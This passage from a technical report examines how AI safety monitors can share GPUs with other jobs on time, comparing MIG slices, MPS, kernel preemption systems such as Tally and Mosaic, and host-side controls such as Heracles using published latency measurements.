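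This is a weak test of isolation. Nvidia reports mean latencies rather than tail latencies. It also says the language model was the bottleneck, but that model had its own GPU in both set-ups, so it is unclear why dividing the other GPU differently changed throughput so much.

### An independent test of timing

In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) studied missed deadlines directly, using six image-recognition models of different sizes on an A100. For each model, they found the highest steady rate at which it never missed a deadline, and checked that rate with three batches of 1,000 images. They then ran two copies of the model side by side. One stayed at that maximum rate, while the other started at one image per second and gradually sped up. If sharing had no effect, the first copy would keep meeting its deadlines however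 busy the second became.

They repeated this with ordinary GPU sharing, with MPS, and with two MIG slices that each had three-sevenths of the GPU's partitionable compute and half its memory.

For the medium-sized models, ordinary sharing caused the most missed deadlines, MPS caused far fewer, and MIG caused almost none, however fast the second copy ran. The large models missed some deadlines under MIG when the second copy ran fast, and Martín and colleagues concluded that MIG's isolation is strong but incomplete. The small models missed few deadlines under any arrangement, though they did slightly worse under MIG, which the researchers attributed to normal variation at very high speeds.

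The researchers also set each model's deadline by how fast it ran in its own slice. Four of the six models ran slower there than on the whole GPU, so their deadlines were looser.

| Model | Images per second, whole A100 | Images per second, MIG slice |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (small) | 147 | 123 |
| ResNet18 (small) | 129 | 118 |
| ConvNeXt Base (medium) | 61 | 54 |
| ViT B 16 (medium) | 95 | 76 |
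| ConvNeXt Large (large) | 52 | 52 |
| ViT L 32 (large) | 55 | 55 |

The unchanged rates for the large models are puzzling, because ConvNeXt Large's throughput rose in proportion to its slice size in another of the paper's tests. Something outside the GPU may have limited those rates.

The checks on those rates could also miss rare failures. If 3,000 images in a row arrive on time, the true share of late ones could still be about 0.1%. At 52 images per second, that is one late image roughly every 19 seconds, which would matter to an inline monitor. Some of the misses under MIG could therefore have happened without a neighbour, although they appeared only as the neighbour sped up.

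Martín and colleagues tested green contexts on Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers, small machines for robots and vehicles. On the Orin Nano, which has eight multiprocessors, they gave four to each copy. Isolation was much poorer than they expected, because the two copies together drew about as much power as the device allows and its clock speed fell by nearly half. On the larger Orin AGX, with the same four multiprocessors per copy and power to spare, the copies missed almost no deadlines. The results were close to those for MIG on the A100.

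Green contexts leave memory undivided, so that success shows only that these image models, at these speeds, seldom competed for it. A language model puts a much heavier load on memory as it generates text, so the B300 experiment is probably the better guide to how a monitor would perform.

### Radio signals beside a language model

A 5G base station processes signals on a strict schedule, with a new time slot every half millisecond. On a shared GPU, this workload is much like an inline monitor, because both do a steady amount of work and their results are of little use if they arrive late.

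In *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this signal processing in one MIG slice of a GH200, a machine that combines a Hopper-generation GPU with a host processor. Another slice served models that answer questions about images. They saturated the radio link and increased from 0 to 20 the number of clients sending questions.

| Measurement | No clients | 20 clients |
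|---|---|---|
| Time slots handled per second, median (target 2,000) | 1,999.9 | 2,000.0 |
| Time slots handled per second, lowest reading | 1,997.9 | 1,997.0 |
| Radio data on time, median reading | 99.984% | 99.984% |
| Radio data on time, 5th percentile of readings | 99.970% | 99.954% |

Timing barely changed. Even at the 5th percentile, the share of late data rose from 0.030% to 0.046%. The radio link performed about as well when the question-answering models ran on a different server.

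The experiment did not test GPU sharing without MIG, because the cluster software gave the whole GPU to the signal processing when MIG was off. The paper cites earlier work in which ordinary GPU sharing disrupted this kind of signal processing, but its own results don't show whether MPS would have prevented the disruption.

Isolation keeps neighbours from slowing a job down, but the model still has to be fast enough for its slice. In their measurements of the question-answering models, a model with 7 billion two-byte weights took 608 milliseconds on average, including the network trip, and never met a half-second limit. A compressed version took 402 milliseconds and met the limit 99% of the time.

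### The translation cache that slices share

Programs refer to their data by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations in memory. It keeps recent translations in a small store called a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that all the MIG slices on a GPU share the last level of this store, so Nvidia's description of separate paths through the entire memory system is too broad. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, has since raised further questions about how completely MIG separates slices.

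The two studies are about security, but the shared store can also affect speed. If a neighbour works through a lot of memory, its translations can push out the monitor's, and the monitor then has to wait while the GPU looks them up again. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) treats this contention as a performance problem to solve in future hardware. It also notes that sharing lets a busy slice use entries that a quiet one doesn't need, and that making the store much bigger is impractical. Such contention might explain why the large models missed deadlines under MIG, but Martín and colleagues did not trace the cause.

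The B300 experiments add only indirect evidence about MIG. Wang and colleagues couldn't turn MIG on in their test environment, so they used their two-halves experiment as a substitute. Half of the work took 20.3 microseconds on one die, and all of it took 29.0 microseconds on the undivided GPU. Two slices that never interfered would therefore finish the work 1.43 times as fast as the undivided GPU. With only the multiprocessors divided, the measured figure was 1.02. The researchers stress that this is not a measurement of MIG, which would also divide the memory. The result still gives operators a reason to test two busy slices together before relying on figures from one slice running alone.

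### Fixed sizes and lost capacity

MIG slices come in a few fixed sizes. Nvidia's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists slices with 10, 20, 40 or 80 gigabytes for an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A monitor that needs 25 gigabytes has to run in a 40-gigabyte slice.

The slice sizes also don't fit together perfectly, because MIG divides compute into sevenths and memory into eighths. Seven of the smallest slices use all the compute but leave 10 gigabytes of memory unassigned. Two 40-gigabyte slices, each with three-sevenths of the compute, use all the memory, so none is left for the last seventh of the compute.

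Turning MIG on can reduce a GPU's capacity before any job starts. CERN's *Efficient Access to Shared GPU Resources*, a series of benchmarks from 2023, found that an A100 lost 10 of its 108 multiprocessors. As a result, a physics simulation ran about 9% slower and training a machine-learning model took 3 to 4% longer. Memory bandwidth did not fall. The loss varies between GPUs. On the B300, a layout with two slices of 70 multiprocessors leaves 8 of the 148 unused, or about 5%.

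Dividing a GPU reduces throughput most for jobs that could use all of it. In CERN's tests, a simulation of 10 million particles took 51 seconds on an undivided A100 and 123 seconds in a slice with three-sevenths of the compute. Running two of these simulations at once in two such slices would therefore take about 123 seconds, 20% longer than the 102 seconds needed to run them one after the other on the whole GPU. But a small monitor would leave most of a GPU idle, so dividing the GPU gets more work done by letting another job run in the second slice.

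A MIG slice is also a hard reservation, so other jobs can't use it when it's idle. If a monitor has half of a GPU and is busy 40% of the time, 30% of the GPU's capacity goes unused. MPS would let another job use that capacity, but with weaker isolation.

The operator can't recover it by resizing slices from minute to minute, either. According to CERN's *Adding and managing GPUs on Kubernetes*, changing the layout means evicting all running processes. Nvidia's *MIG on DGX Station* gives similar steps, in which the operator destroys the existing slices and then creates new ones. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes a feature, enabled by default since version 1.36, that lets the scheduler allocate slices created on demand. This helps when part of a GPU is free, but a monitor that needs a bigger slice still has to restart in it and reload its model.

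### Safety workloads that fit in a slice

Memory capacity determines whether a monitor fits in a slice, and memory bandwidth largely determines how fast it generates text. The next table shows estimates of how long a 200-token verdict would take on an 80-gigabyte H100. The estimates assume that bandwidth is divided in the same proportion as memory, as in CERN's figures for the A100, and exclude the time spent reading the transcript.

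| Slice | How many fit on one GPU | 1 billion two-byte weights | 8 billion one-byte weights | 8 billion two-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB, 1/7 of compute | 7 | 1.0 s | 3.8 s | Does not fit |
| 20 GB, 2/7 of compute | 3 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| 40 GB, 3/7 of compute | 2 | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s |
| 80 GB, whole GPU | 1 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |

The 8-billion-weight monitor from the first section had to return a verdict within 1.5 seconds, and it missed that limit when a neighbour took half of the bandwidth. Moving it into a 40-gigabyte slice doesn't solve the problem, because a verdict still takes 1.9 seconds and now takes that long even when the neighbour is idle. The developer would have to give the monitor a whole GPU, or compress its weights to one byte each and then check that compression hasn't made its judgements worse.

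Long transcripts need more memory because a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, about 0.13 megabytes per token for a typical model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, so the monitor would have at most 4 gigabytes free in a 20-gigabyte slice. That is enough for about 30,000 tokens across all the transcripts it is reading at once. Reading is also slower in a slice. If a whole GPU reads a transcript in 0.3 seconds, a slice with three-sevenths of the compute needs about 0.7 seconds.

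Slices therefore suit small inline monitors that read single messages or short actions, especially where a crash in another job must not stop them. They also suit test runs on small models and much of the everyday debugging in safety research. For research that can tolerate an occasional slow hour, MPS or time-slicing may be better, since both let one job use capacity that another leaves idle. Probes read the internal activity of the model they check, so it is usually simplest to run them on the same GPUs as that model.

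The most capable monitors need whole GPUs, and usually several. The 140-gigabyte model from the previous section is too big for one H100, and the model that OpenAI uses to review its coding agents is probably much larger. Joining slices from different GPUs wouldn't help because, according to AWS, MIG doesn't support the direct links between GPUs that such models depend on. The same limit rules out slices for evaluations of frontier models, most incident investigations and any research that trains a large model.

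## Letting urgent work go first on a shared GPU

An operator could avoid the idle capacity that comes with MIG slices by giving the monitor the whole GPU whenever a transcript arrives and running background jobs in between. This works only if the GPU can switch to the monitor almost immediately, but GPUs have no good way to abandon a task partway through.

### Why a running kernel is hard to interrupt

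Programs send work to a GPU as kernels, which are functions such as a matrix multiplication. A language model runs a long series of kernels for every token it generates. Each kernel consists of many thread blocks, which are groups of parallel calculations, and the blocks can run in any order. The GPU's block scheduler places each block on a multiprocessor with enough free registers (small, fast storage) and other resources, and the block stays there until it finishes.

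*Tally* (Zhao, Jayarajan and Pekhimenko, 2024) reports that software cannot end a running kernel on a modern GPU, and that the GPU switches between jobs only when a kernel finishes. An urgent request may therefore have to wait for another job's kernel, and the length of the wait depends on that job. When the researchers trained ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, on an A100, 99.3% of its kernels finished within 0.1 milliseconds. When they trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model, 5.6% of the kernels ran for more than 3.93 milliseconds, which is long enough for BERT, a small language model, to answer an entire request.

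A job sharing the GPU can delay urgent work without computing anything, because it still holds registers. In *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper*, Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, write ten tokens on an H100. At the start of each token, they also launched a kernel that slept for about 10 milliseconds, with one block on every multiprocessor holding 2,048 of its 65,536 registers. Llama's fifth kernel needed 64,512 registers per block, but only 63,488 remained, so it could not start until the sleeping kernel finished. The 90th-percentile time per token rose from 7.53 to 16.56 milliseconds. At those speeds, a 200-token verdict would take 3.3 seconds instead of 1.5.

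### Priorities, pairing rules and smaller pieces

The simplest remedy is to set stream priorities. A stream is a queue of kernels that run in order, and CUDA lets a program give one stream higher priority than another. The GPU then favours blocks from the higher-priority stream when a multiprocessor has room, but does not preempt blocks that are already running.

Scheduling software can shorten the wait by launching background kernels only when they seem to fit. Orion, a 2024 research system, pairs kernels with complementary needs, such as one that mostly calculates and one that mostly moves data. Elvinger and colleagues built a pair that this rule would accept, and the data-moving kernel took twice as long as it did alone. The calculating kernel was already issuing 3.99 instructions per cycle, and an H100 multiprocessor can issue at most four.

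A more drastic remedy is to stop the background kernel and restart it later. REEF, a 2022 system for AMD GPUs, stops the kernel within microseconds by discarding its unfinished work. This is safe only if running the kernel twice gives the same result as running it once. A kernel that adds to a running total in memory, for example, could count some items twice.

Tally stops background work at the end of a block instead. Because blocks don't depend on each other, this is safe for nearly all kernels. Tally intercepts the background job's code on its way to the GPU and rewrites each kernel in one of two ways. Take a kernel with 16 blocks:

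- With slicing, Tally launches it as four smaller kernels of four blocks each. Each of these would normally number its blocks from 0 to 3 and repeat the first quarter of the work, so Tally adds an offset that makes the second piece do blocks 4 to 7, and so on. If urgent work arrives, Tally holds back the next piece.
- With preemption, Tally launches only a few worker blocks, say two. Each worker takes the next number from a shared counter, does that block's work and returns for another. If urgent work arrives, Tally sets a flag that the workers check between blocks, and they stop. The counter records where to resume.

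The delay before the workers stop is roughly the kernel's running time multiplied by the number of workers and divided by the number of blocks. If two workers take 8 milliseconds to run the 16 blocks, the delay is about 1 millisecond. While the job runs, Tally measures the speed of each kernel under several settings, then uses the fastest setting whose estimated delay is under a threshold, 0.0316 milliseconds by default.

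The threshold guides that choice but can't be a firm limit, because Tally cannot interrupt a block. For Whisper, the researchers estimated that switching at the end of a block takes about 0.3 milliseconds, which is nearly ten times the threshold but still far less than the 10 milliseconds they estimated for switching at the end of a kernel.

### Tally's measurements

The Tally paper tested each of six inference models alongside each of six training jobs on an A100, with inference as the urgent work. The inference models ranged from ResNet-50, which takes 1.37 milliseconds per request, to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which takes 1.9 seconds. Requests followed the uneven pattern of a real Microsoft cloud service and kept the inference model busy half the time. TGS, one of the rival methods, slows the background job when the urgent job's performance drops.

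| Method | Average increase in the urgent model's p99 latency | Tally's total throughput compared with this method |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | 252.3% | 105.2% |
| MPS | 345.0% | 83.6% |
| MPS with priorities | 195.5% | 80.6% |
| TGS | 188.9% | 80.3% |
| Tally | 7.2% | |

If a monitor's p99 latency is one second when it runs alone, the average increase would bring it to about 1.07 seconds under Tally and 2.9 seconds under TGS. Across the workload pairs tested, the increase was at most 23% under Tally and ranged from 15.6% to 751.7% under TGS.

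To measure how much of this comes from splitting kernels, Zhao and colleagues ran a separate experiment with BERT as the urgent model beside each of the six training jobs. When they launched every kernel on arrival, BERT's p99 latency rose as much as 30-fold. When they gave BERT priority but left kernels whole, it still slowed down by up to 10 times. When they also split kernels, latency rose by 4.0% on average and 6.2% at worst.

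Tally does so well partly because it runs background kernels only while the urgent model is idle, so the two jobs seldom compete for resources. But the background job's rewritten kernels run about 25% slower on average, and it gets little time when the urgent model is busy. When the urgent model was idle only 10% of the time, the two jobs together did 1.19 times the work of one job with a GPU to itself under Tally, compared with 1.65 times under TGS. Tally is therefore a good match for a monitor with quiet spells.

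Tally also supports only one urgent job per GPU, so two monitors on the same GPU would need another arrangement. Some of Nvidia's library kernels are closed-source, so Tally has to replace them with open alternatives of similar speed. Tally doesn't split kernels whose blocks must all run at once to exchange results. None of the tested models used such kernels, but a new research job might.

### How kernels slow each other down

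Most other systems run the urgent and background kernels at the same time, because that gets more work out of the GPU. Giving the urgent job priority then doesn't isolate it, because priority affects which blocks start first, and blocks from both jobs compete for the same hardware once they are running. Elvinger and colleagues wrote kernels that each strain one part of the GPU and ran them beside other work.

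| What the two jobs shared | Neighbour | Effect on the other job |
|---|---|---|
| Room for blocks on each multiprocessor | A sleeping kernel | Llama's time per token rose from 7.53 to 16.56 ms |
| Instruction slots in each multiprocessor | A kernel issuing 3.45 of a possible 4 instructions per cycle | Gemma 3 1B's time per token rose from 5.59 to 10.74 ms |
| Main cache only | A copying kernel | An identical copying kernel took up to 2.15 times as long |
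| Main cache and memory bandwidth | A kernel copying 4 gigabytes | Llama's time per token rose from 16.9 to 22 ms |

In the last two rows, green contexts kept the jobs on separate multiprocessors, so the slowdown came from the memory system that all multiprocessors share. Confining Llama to 64 of the 132 multiprocessors had already raised its time per token by 19%, from 14.2 to 16.9 milliseconds, and the neighbouring job added another 30%.

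Some of these slowdowns appear suddenly. Gemma, a small language model from Google, took 6.00 milliseconds per token when its neighbour issued about two instructions per cycle, barely more than when it ran alone. Its time nearly doubled only as the neighbour approached the limit. The two copying kernels didn't slow each other while each copied 8 megabytes or less. At 16 megabytes, their combined data no longer fitted in the H100's 50-megabyte cache, and the slowdown peaked at 2.15 times. Beyond 26 megabytes it fell to about 1.12 times, because each kernel had too much data for the cache even when it ran alone. Testing only a very small and a very large neighbour would have missed the worst case.

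The shared cache and memory are also the weak point of LithOS, which Coppock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe as a first step towards an operating system for GPUs. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, want to fill idle GPUs because a Meta advertising service kept its GPUs only 20 to 40% utilised over a week. They also want to keep jobs strongly isolated, without changes to the jobs' code. LithOS hands out multiprocessors in pairs and gives each kernel roughly as many as it needs. Kernels that run at the same time then share no multiprocessors, which removes the kinds of contention in the table's first two rows.

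In *Mosaic*, Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that LithOS doesn't account for contention in the main cache or memory. LithOS is not publicly available, so they tested a substitute on an H100. They used green contexts to give the urgent model enough multiprocessors to stay within 10% of its normal speed, and gave the rest to a background model. The urgent model's p99 latency still rose to between 1.1 and 7 times its normal value. LithOS might do better, because it adjusts the split for each kernel, while the substitute used one fixed split.

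### A high-priority model that missed more deadlines

In *Strait*, Zhao and Georgantas (2026) tested priorities on an Nvidia L4, a smaller data-centre GPU. They gave ResNet-50 high priority in both the server's queue and the GPU's streams, and ran it alongside a low-priority model. That model was first YOLOv8n, a light object-detection model, then VGG-19, which needs a lot of computation, and finally RoBERTa, a language model that makes heavy use of memory. They cut the request rate at each step, in the ratio 3:2:1. ResNet-50 met a smaller share of its deadlines each time, even though it received fewer requests.

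In one profiled case, a single ResNet-50 request took more than 3.6 times as long when sharing the GPU with RoBERTa as it did alone. Its kernels ran over 3.4 times slower, and the gaps between them grew more than 6.6-fold because its blocks had to wait for registers and other resources before they could start. ResNet-50's priority was the same beside YOLOv8n, but the request took only 1.79 times as long as it did alone.

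The Strait system tries to prevent this by predicting how much a new batch of requests will slow the batches already running. It does not start low-priority work that would make a high-priority batch late. Zhao and Georgantas compared it with XSched, which makes no predictions and stops launching low-priority kernels when high-priority ones arrive.

| Most of the load | High-priority deadlines missed: Strait | XSched | Low-priority deadlines missed: Strait | XSched |
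|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority requests | 1.43% | 2.07% | 1.20% | 29.89% |
| Low-priority requests | 0.69% | 0.043% | 4.27% | 11.41% |

Low-priority work fares much better under Strait. But a small monitor sharing a GPU with background jobs resembles the second row, where XSched missed about one urgent deadline in 2,300 and Strait missed one in 145. If a late verdict does real harm, XSched's cruder rule is the better choice there. Both results come from models with fixed-size inputs and outputs, which are easier to schedule than a language model writing a verdict of unknown length.

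### Predicting interference before admitting work

Strait's approach depends on good predictions, and a GPU's overall utilisation figures are a poor basis for them. In *PairSight*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of operators on separate multiprocessors of an A100. An operator is one step of a neural network, usually a single kernel. Compute-heavy operators kept nearly their full speed beside any neighbour. Memory-heavy operators often slowed down markedly, even beside a compute-heavy neighbour, which is the pairing that Orion's rule favours. The slowdown also varied widely among memory-heavy operators. One was almost unaffected, while another ran at nearly full speed beside one neighbour but took more than twice as long beside a different one.

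A model's average utilisation blends all these operators together, so someone running the cluster can't tell from it which steps will slow down. Pooling data can also hide the neighbour's part in the slowdown. Across 7,700 pairs, Liu and colleagues found no hardware measurement of the neighbour that correlated with the slowdown. But when they grouped the pairs by target and split of multiprocessors, the slowdown grew with the neighbour's memory traffic in two-thirds of the groups.

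PairSight profiles each job's operators while that job runs alone, then predicts how long each job will take when the two run together. Its average error for the urgent job was 4.3%, compared with 19.0% for a rule that only sorts operators into compute-heavy and memory-heavy. Summing the measurements for each stretch of up to 16 operators raised the error only to 5.1%. Removing the information about the other job raised it to 7.7%, so that information mattered more than having a separate profile for every operator.

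Mosaic uses predictions of this kind to decide whether each background kernel may start. It adds up the time the urgent request has taken so far, the predicted time for the part that would overlap with the background kernel, and the normal time for the rest. If the total exceeds the operator's limit, the background kernel waits. Suppose a request takes 100 milliseconds alone and the operator allows 10% more, so the limit is 110 milliseconds. The first half of the work took 54 milliseconds. A background kernel would stretch the next 2 milliseconds of work to 5, and the remaining 48 should run normally. The total is 107 milliseconds, so the kernel may start. If it would stretch those 2 milliseconds to 9, the total would be 111 and it would have to wait.

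Strati and colleagues tested this with five models on an H100. With a 10% allowance, at most 1.0% of urgent requests were late. The share was 0.9% to 14% under Orion and 26% to 99% when they ran the two jobs in ordinary streams. In one case with a looser limit, 1.2% were late.

Keeping those limits can slow the background job almost to a stop. The next table converts the researchers' slowdown figures into the background job's average speed, as a share of its speed when it has a GPU to itself.

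| Background model | 10% slowdown allowed | 25% allowed | 60% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 53% | 57% |
| MobileNet | 49% | 57% | 62% |
| BERT | 53% | 57% | 66% |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 6% | 57% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 10% | 56% |

Strati and colleagues put the break-even point at 50% of the background job's normal speed. Below that, the job takes more than twice as long, so running both jobs on one GPU costs more than renting two. With a 10% allowance, only BERT exceeds 50% on average. Llama would need 50 days for a job that normally takes one day.

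This calculation counts the shared GPU's time against both jobs until the background one finishes. It fits a temporary service better than a permanent monitor, which keeps its GPU all year whether or not anything else runs there. For the monitor, any background work is a gain, but 2% of a GPU is a small one when verdicts may take 10% longer.

### Guarantees beside an unfamiliar neighbour

The Tally and Mosaic papers both use the word "guarantee" for what their systems provide. Their evidence is percentiles measured with particular models on particular GPUs, and neither paper proves an upper limit on delay. A system that meets its p99 target can still deliver 1% of verdicts late.

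Safety teams often can't choose which jobs share their GPU. A research group may start a job with kernels that nobody has profiled, which makes predictions much less reliable. For pairs of jobs involving Llama, PairSight's average prediction error for the urgent job was 10.3% when its training data included such pairs and 30.2% when the data covered only older models. With an error of 30.2%, a verdict predicted to take 1.2 seconds could take 1.56 seconds and miss a 1.5-second limit. Running a hundred new experiments for each pair reduced the error to 13.5%.

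Mosaic's predictor had a median error of 8% on unfamiliar kernels on an H100 when two kernels could share multiprocessors, but one prediction in twenty was wrong by about 48% or more. If a bad prediction delays a request, the delay uses up some of the request's allowance, and Mosaic can partly compensate by holding back the next background kernels. It can't stop a kernel that is already running. Mosaic also needs a profile of every kernel before it can predict anything, fresh calibration for each type of GPU, and a few trial runs of each pair of jobs to choose how to divide the multiprocessors.

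Strait needs less preparation, since it corrects its predictions after every batch. Under heavy load, however, it mostly underestimated the most severe interference, because such cases were too rare to learn from. A monitor is most likely to miss its deadline in these cases.

Tally's low latency is the result most likely to carry over to an unfamiliar job, because Tally doesn't have to predict how two jobs will interact. It runs them at different times and only has to measure how quickly each background kernel can stop, which it generally does within minutes of the job's start. During those minutes it has to try settings whose delay it hasn't yet measured. It also can't interrupt a faulty kernel whose blocks never finish, so if such blocks fill every multiprocessor, the monitor waits until somebody kills the job. A MIG slice would keep that kernel off the monitor's multiprocessors, so an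 operator could run new jobs in a separate slice, or on another GPU, until someone has profiled them.

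## Resources that GPU partitions leave shared: host, network, storage and power

Moving an unfamiliar job to another GPU doesn't fully protect a monitor from it. GPUs in the same server usually share a host processor, local disks and a power supply, and all servers in a cluster share a network and central storage.

Suppose a safety team wants to evaluate the 140-gigabyte model from the section on schedulers. The model fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s, so the evaluation uses two of a server's eight GPUs while other teams' jobs run on the other six. The evaluation has its two GPUs to itself, but every step of the run also depends on resources it shares with those jobs.

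| Step | Shared resource | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights, writing logs | Disks and central storage | Limits on each job's read and write speed |
| Preparing inputs | Processor cores, cache, memory bandwidth | Dedicated cores, cache partitions, bandwidth throttling |
| Moving data to the GPU | The link between host and GPU | Placing heavy users on different links |
| Exchanging data with other servers | Cables, switches, network cards | Traffic classes and bandwidth limits |
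| Computing on the GPU | Power and cooling | Power caps, fixed clock speeds |

### Storage

If a training job uses half of the storage bandwidth to save its progress while the evaluation is loading its weights, the 70-second load from the earlier example takes 140 seconds.

On Linux, an operator can use the io.max setting to cap how fast a group of processes reads and writes a local disk. Similar caps on each server do less to protect central storage, because a hundred servers limited to 500 megabytes per second each can still draw 50 gigabytes per second together. A safety team can avoid most contention for central storage by keeping local-disk copies of the models it evaluates most often.

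Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025), in *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, tested disk limits on servers with eight A100s each. They ran a small inference job beside two other jobs. One repeatedly read large files from disk, processed them on a GPU and wrote the results back, and the other trained a model. Limiting disk traffic to between 100 and 500 megabytes per second, together with caps on GPU use, lowered the inference job's p99 latency only from 20.0 to 19.0 milliseconds, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The jobs also competed for resources other than the disks, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the disks.

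When shared storage is slow, an evaluation that waits for it to confirm each log entry also slows down. If the evaluation carries on without waiting, a crash can destroy the most recent entries, which may be the ones an incident investigator needs most. Writing logs to a local disk first and copying them to central storage later reduces both problems, provided that other workloads on the host haven't filled the disk.

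### Cache and memory on the host processor

If the host processor falls behind in preparing text and launching kernels, the GPU has to wait. In the first section's example, a 200-token verdict took just under a second. If a busy host adds 3 milliseconds to each token, the verdict takes 1.56 seconds and misses its 1.5-second limit, even though nothing has disturbed the GPU itself. Serving software can hide some of this delay by preparing the next step while the GPU works on the current one.

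Even with its own processor cores, the monitor usually shares the last-level cache (the processor's largest) and the connection to main memory with other cores on the same chip.

Cache partitioning, such as Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, lets the operator divide the last-level cache between groups of cores. The cache consists of sections called ways, and each group can store new data only in the ways assigned to it. If a cache has 20 ways and the monitor's cores have 8 to themselves, a neighbour can't push the monitor's data out of those 8. But a neighbour with less cache has to fetch more data from main memory, so protecting the monitor's cache can make competition for memory bandwidth worse.

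Memory-bandwidth throttling limits competition for host memory bandwidth by slowing a neighbouring workload's memory requests. Software can do this crudely by taking cores away from the neighbour. Newer server processors can delay requests from chosen cores in hardware, but this can also slow requests for data already in the shared cache. The basic form of hardware throttling doesn't cover data that a GPU or network card reads directly from host memory.

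### Heracles

*Heracles* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2015), from Stanford and Google, is the classic demonstration that these controls can work together. The researchers first measured how badly background work disturbed three Google services by running each service beside programs that each strained one resource. The table gives each service's tail latency at half of its peak load, as a percentage of its target, so anything above 100% misses the target.

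| What the neighbour strained | Web search | Text clustering | Key-value store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the last-level cache | 116% | Over 300% | 138% |
| Memory bandwidth | Over 300% | Over 300% | Over 300% |
| Processor power | 114% | 92% | 224% |
| Outgoing network bandwidth | 38% | 59% | Over 300% |
| Several at once (an image-labelling job) | Over 300% | 239% | Over 300% |

In the last row, the services and the image-labelling job ran in separate containers, and the operating system gave the job very low priority. This isolation failed for all three services, even at 5% of peak load. An operator who puts a monitor and a background job in containers and sets processor shares gets roughly the same isolation.

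Lo and colleagues noticed that background jobs seriously harmed a service's performance only once they had nearly exhausted a shared resource. They therefore built Heracles, a feedback controller that lets background work grow until a resource is close to its limit. Heracles gives the service and the background jobs separate cores and cache partitions, and adjusts the division as they run.

Every 15 seconds, Heracles measures the service's tail latency and load. If latency exceeds the target, it stops all background work for a period such as five minutes. It also stops background work when load exceeds 85% of the machine's peak, and allows it again when load falls below 80%. When latency is within 10% of the target, background jobs can't take more resources, and within 5%, Heracles starts taking cores away from them.

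Heracles also runs faster checks alongside these. Every two seconds, it takes cores away from background jobs if memory traffic has reached 90% of its maximum, and lowers the clock speed of their cores if the processor is near its power limit and the service's cores are running too slowly. Every second, it resets the background jobs' network limit. If the service is sending 20 gigabits per second (Gbps) over a 100 Gbps link, Heracles reserves another 5 Gbps for sudden growth and lets background jobs send 75 Gbps.

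Lo and colleagues ran this controller on tens of search servers for 12 hours, with recorded search traffic that varied between 20% and 90% of peak. They measured search and background work each as a share of what a machine could do if it ran nothing else, then added the two shares. The total averaged 90% and never fell below 80%, and search never missed its latency target. They estimated that the controller would let a cluster that was already 75% busy do 15% more work for the same total cost, and let one that was only 20% busy do about four times as much work as before.

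The target for the whole search cluster was a 30-second average, which is easier to meet than a limit on every request, although each server also had its own p99 target. The services didn't use disks, so the experiment didn't test storage interference. Heracles also protected only one service per machine and needed a prebuilt model of that service's memory bandwidth use.

A monitor would also have trouble supplying the latency measurements that Heracles depends on. Google's services handled enough requests in 15 seconds to give a meaningful p99. A monitor that handles ten requests per second produces 150 measurements in that time, so its p99 depends on the slowest one or two. Collecting 1,000 measurements would take 100 seconds, so the controller would react more slowly. The operator could send the monitor extra test requests, which use capacity, or rely more on the faster checks of memory,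 power and network traffic.

Later researchers extended this approach on ordinary processors. *Hardware-Level QoS Enforcement Features* (2025), a survey of hardware controls, lists CoPart, which coordinates cache partitions with memory-bandwidth limits, and CLITE, which places several latency-critical jobs on one machine. On GPU servers, the controller must also handle the link between the host and the GPUs.

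### The link between host and GPU

In most servers this link is PCI Express (PCIe), a standard connection that disks and network cards also use. Several devices often connect through one PCIe switch and compete for its bandwidth. Even with MIG, the slices of one GPU share its PCIe connection.

Text puts almost no load on the link. A 30,000-token transcript is about 120 kilobytes and crosses in about 5 microseconds at 25 gigabytes per second. Contention matters much more when the serving software moves a model's intermediate results to host memory to free space on the GPU. At 0.13 megabytes per token, the results for that transcript come to 3.9 gigabytes. Bringing them back takes about 0.16 seconds, or 0.31 seconds if a neighbour takes half the bandwidth.

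Darzi and colleagues built a controller to reduce this contention. If the inference job's p99 latency stays above target for three measurement periods in a row, the controller can limit a neighbour's disk traffic, move the inference job to a slice on a quieter PCIe path or give it a bigger slice.

| Set-up | p99 latency (target 15 ms) | Requests over 15 ms | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed MIG slices | 20.0 ms | 16.4% | 100% |
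| Moving the job only | 17.8 ms | 13.0% | 98% |
| Resizing slices only | 17.2 ms | 12.2% | 98% |
| Full controller | 16.5 ms | 11.1% | 97% |

The full controller helped, but the job still missed its target. With a language model of 7 billion weights, the p99 time to the first token fell from 232 to 199 milliseconds, just under a 200-millisecond target. The neighbours strained both PCIe and the GPU, and the results don't include the inference job running alone, so it's unclear how much of the delay PCIe caused.

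This controller also has weaker tools than Heracles for protecting the job. It slows neighbours down or moves the job away from them, while Heracles can stop background work entirely. Resizing a slice took 18 seconds on average, and the controller then relaunches the job. An inline monitor that receives 50 actions a second would fall 900 actions behind during those 18 seconds unless a second copy took over.

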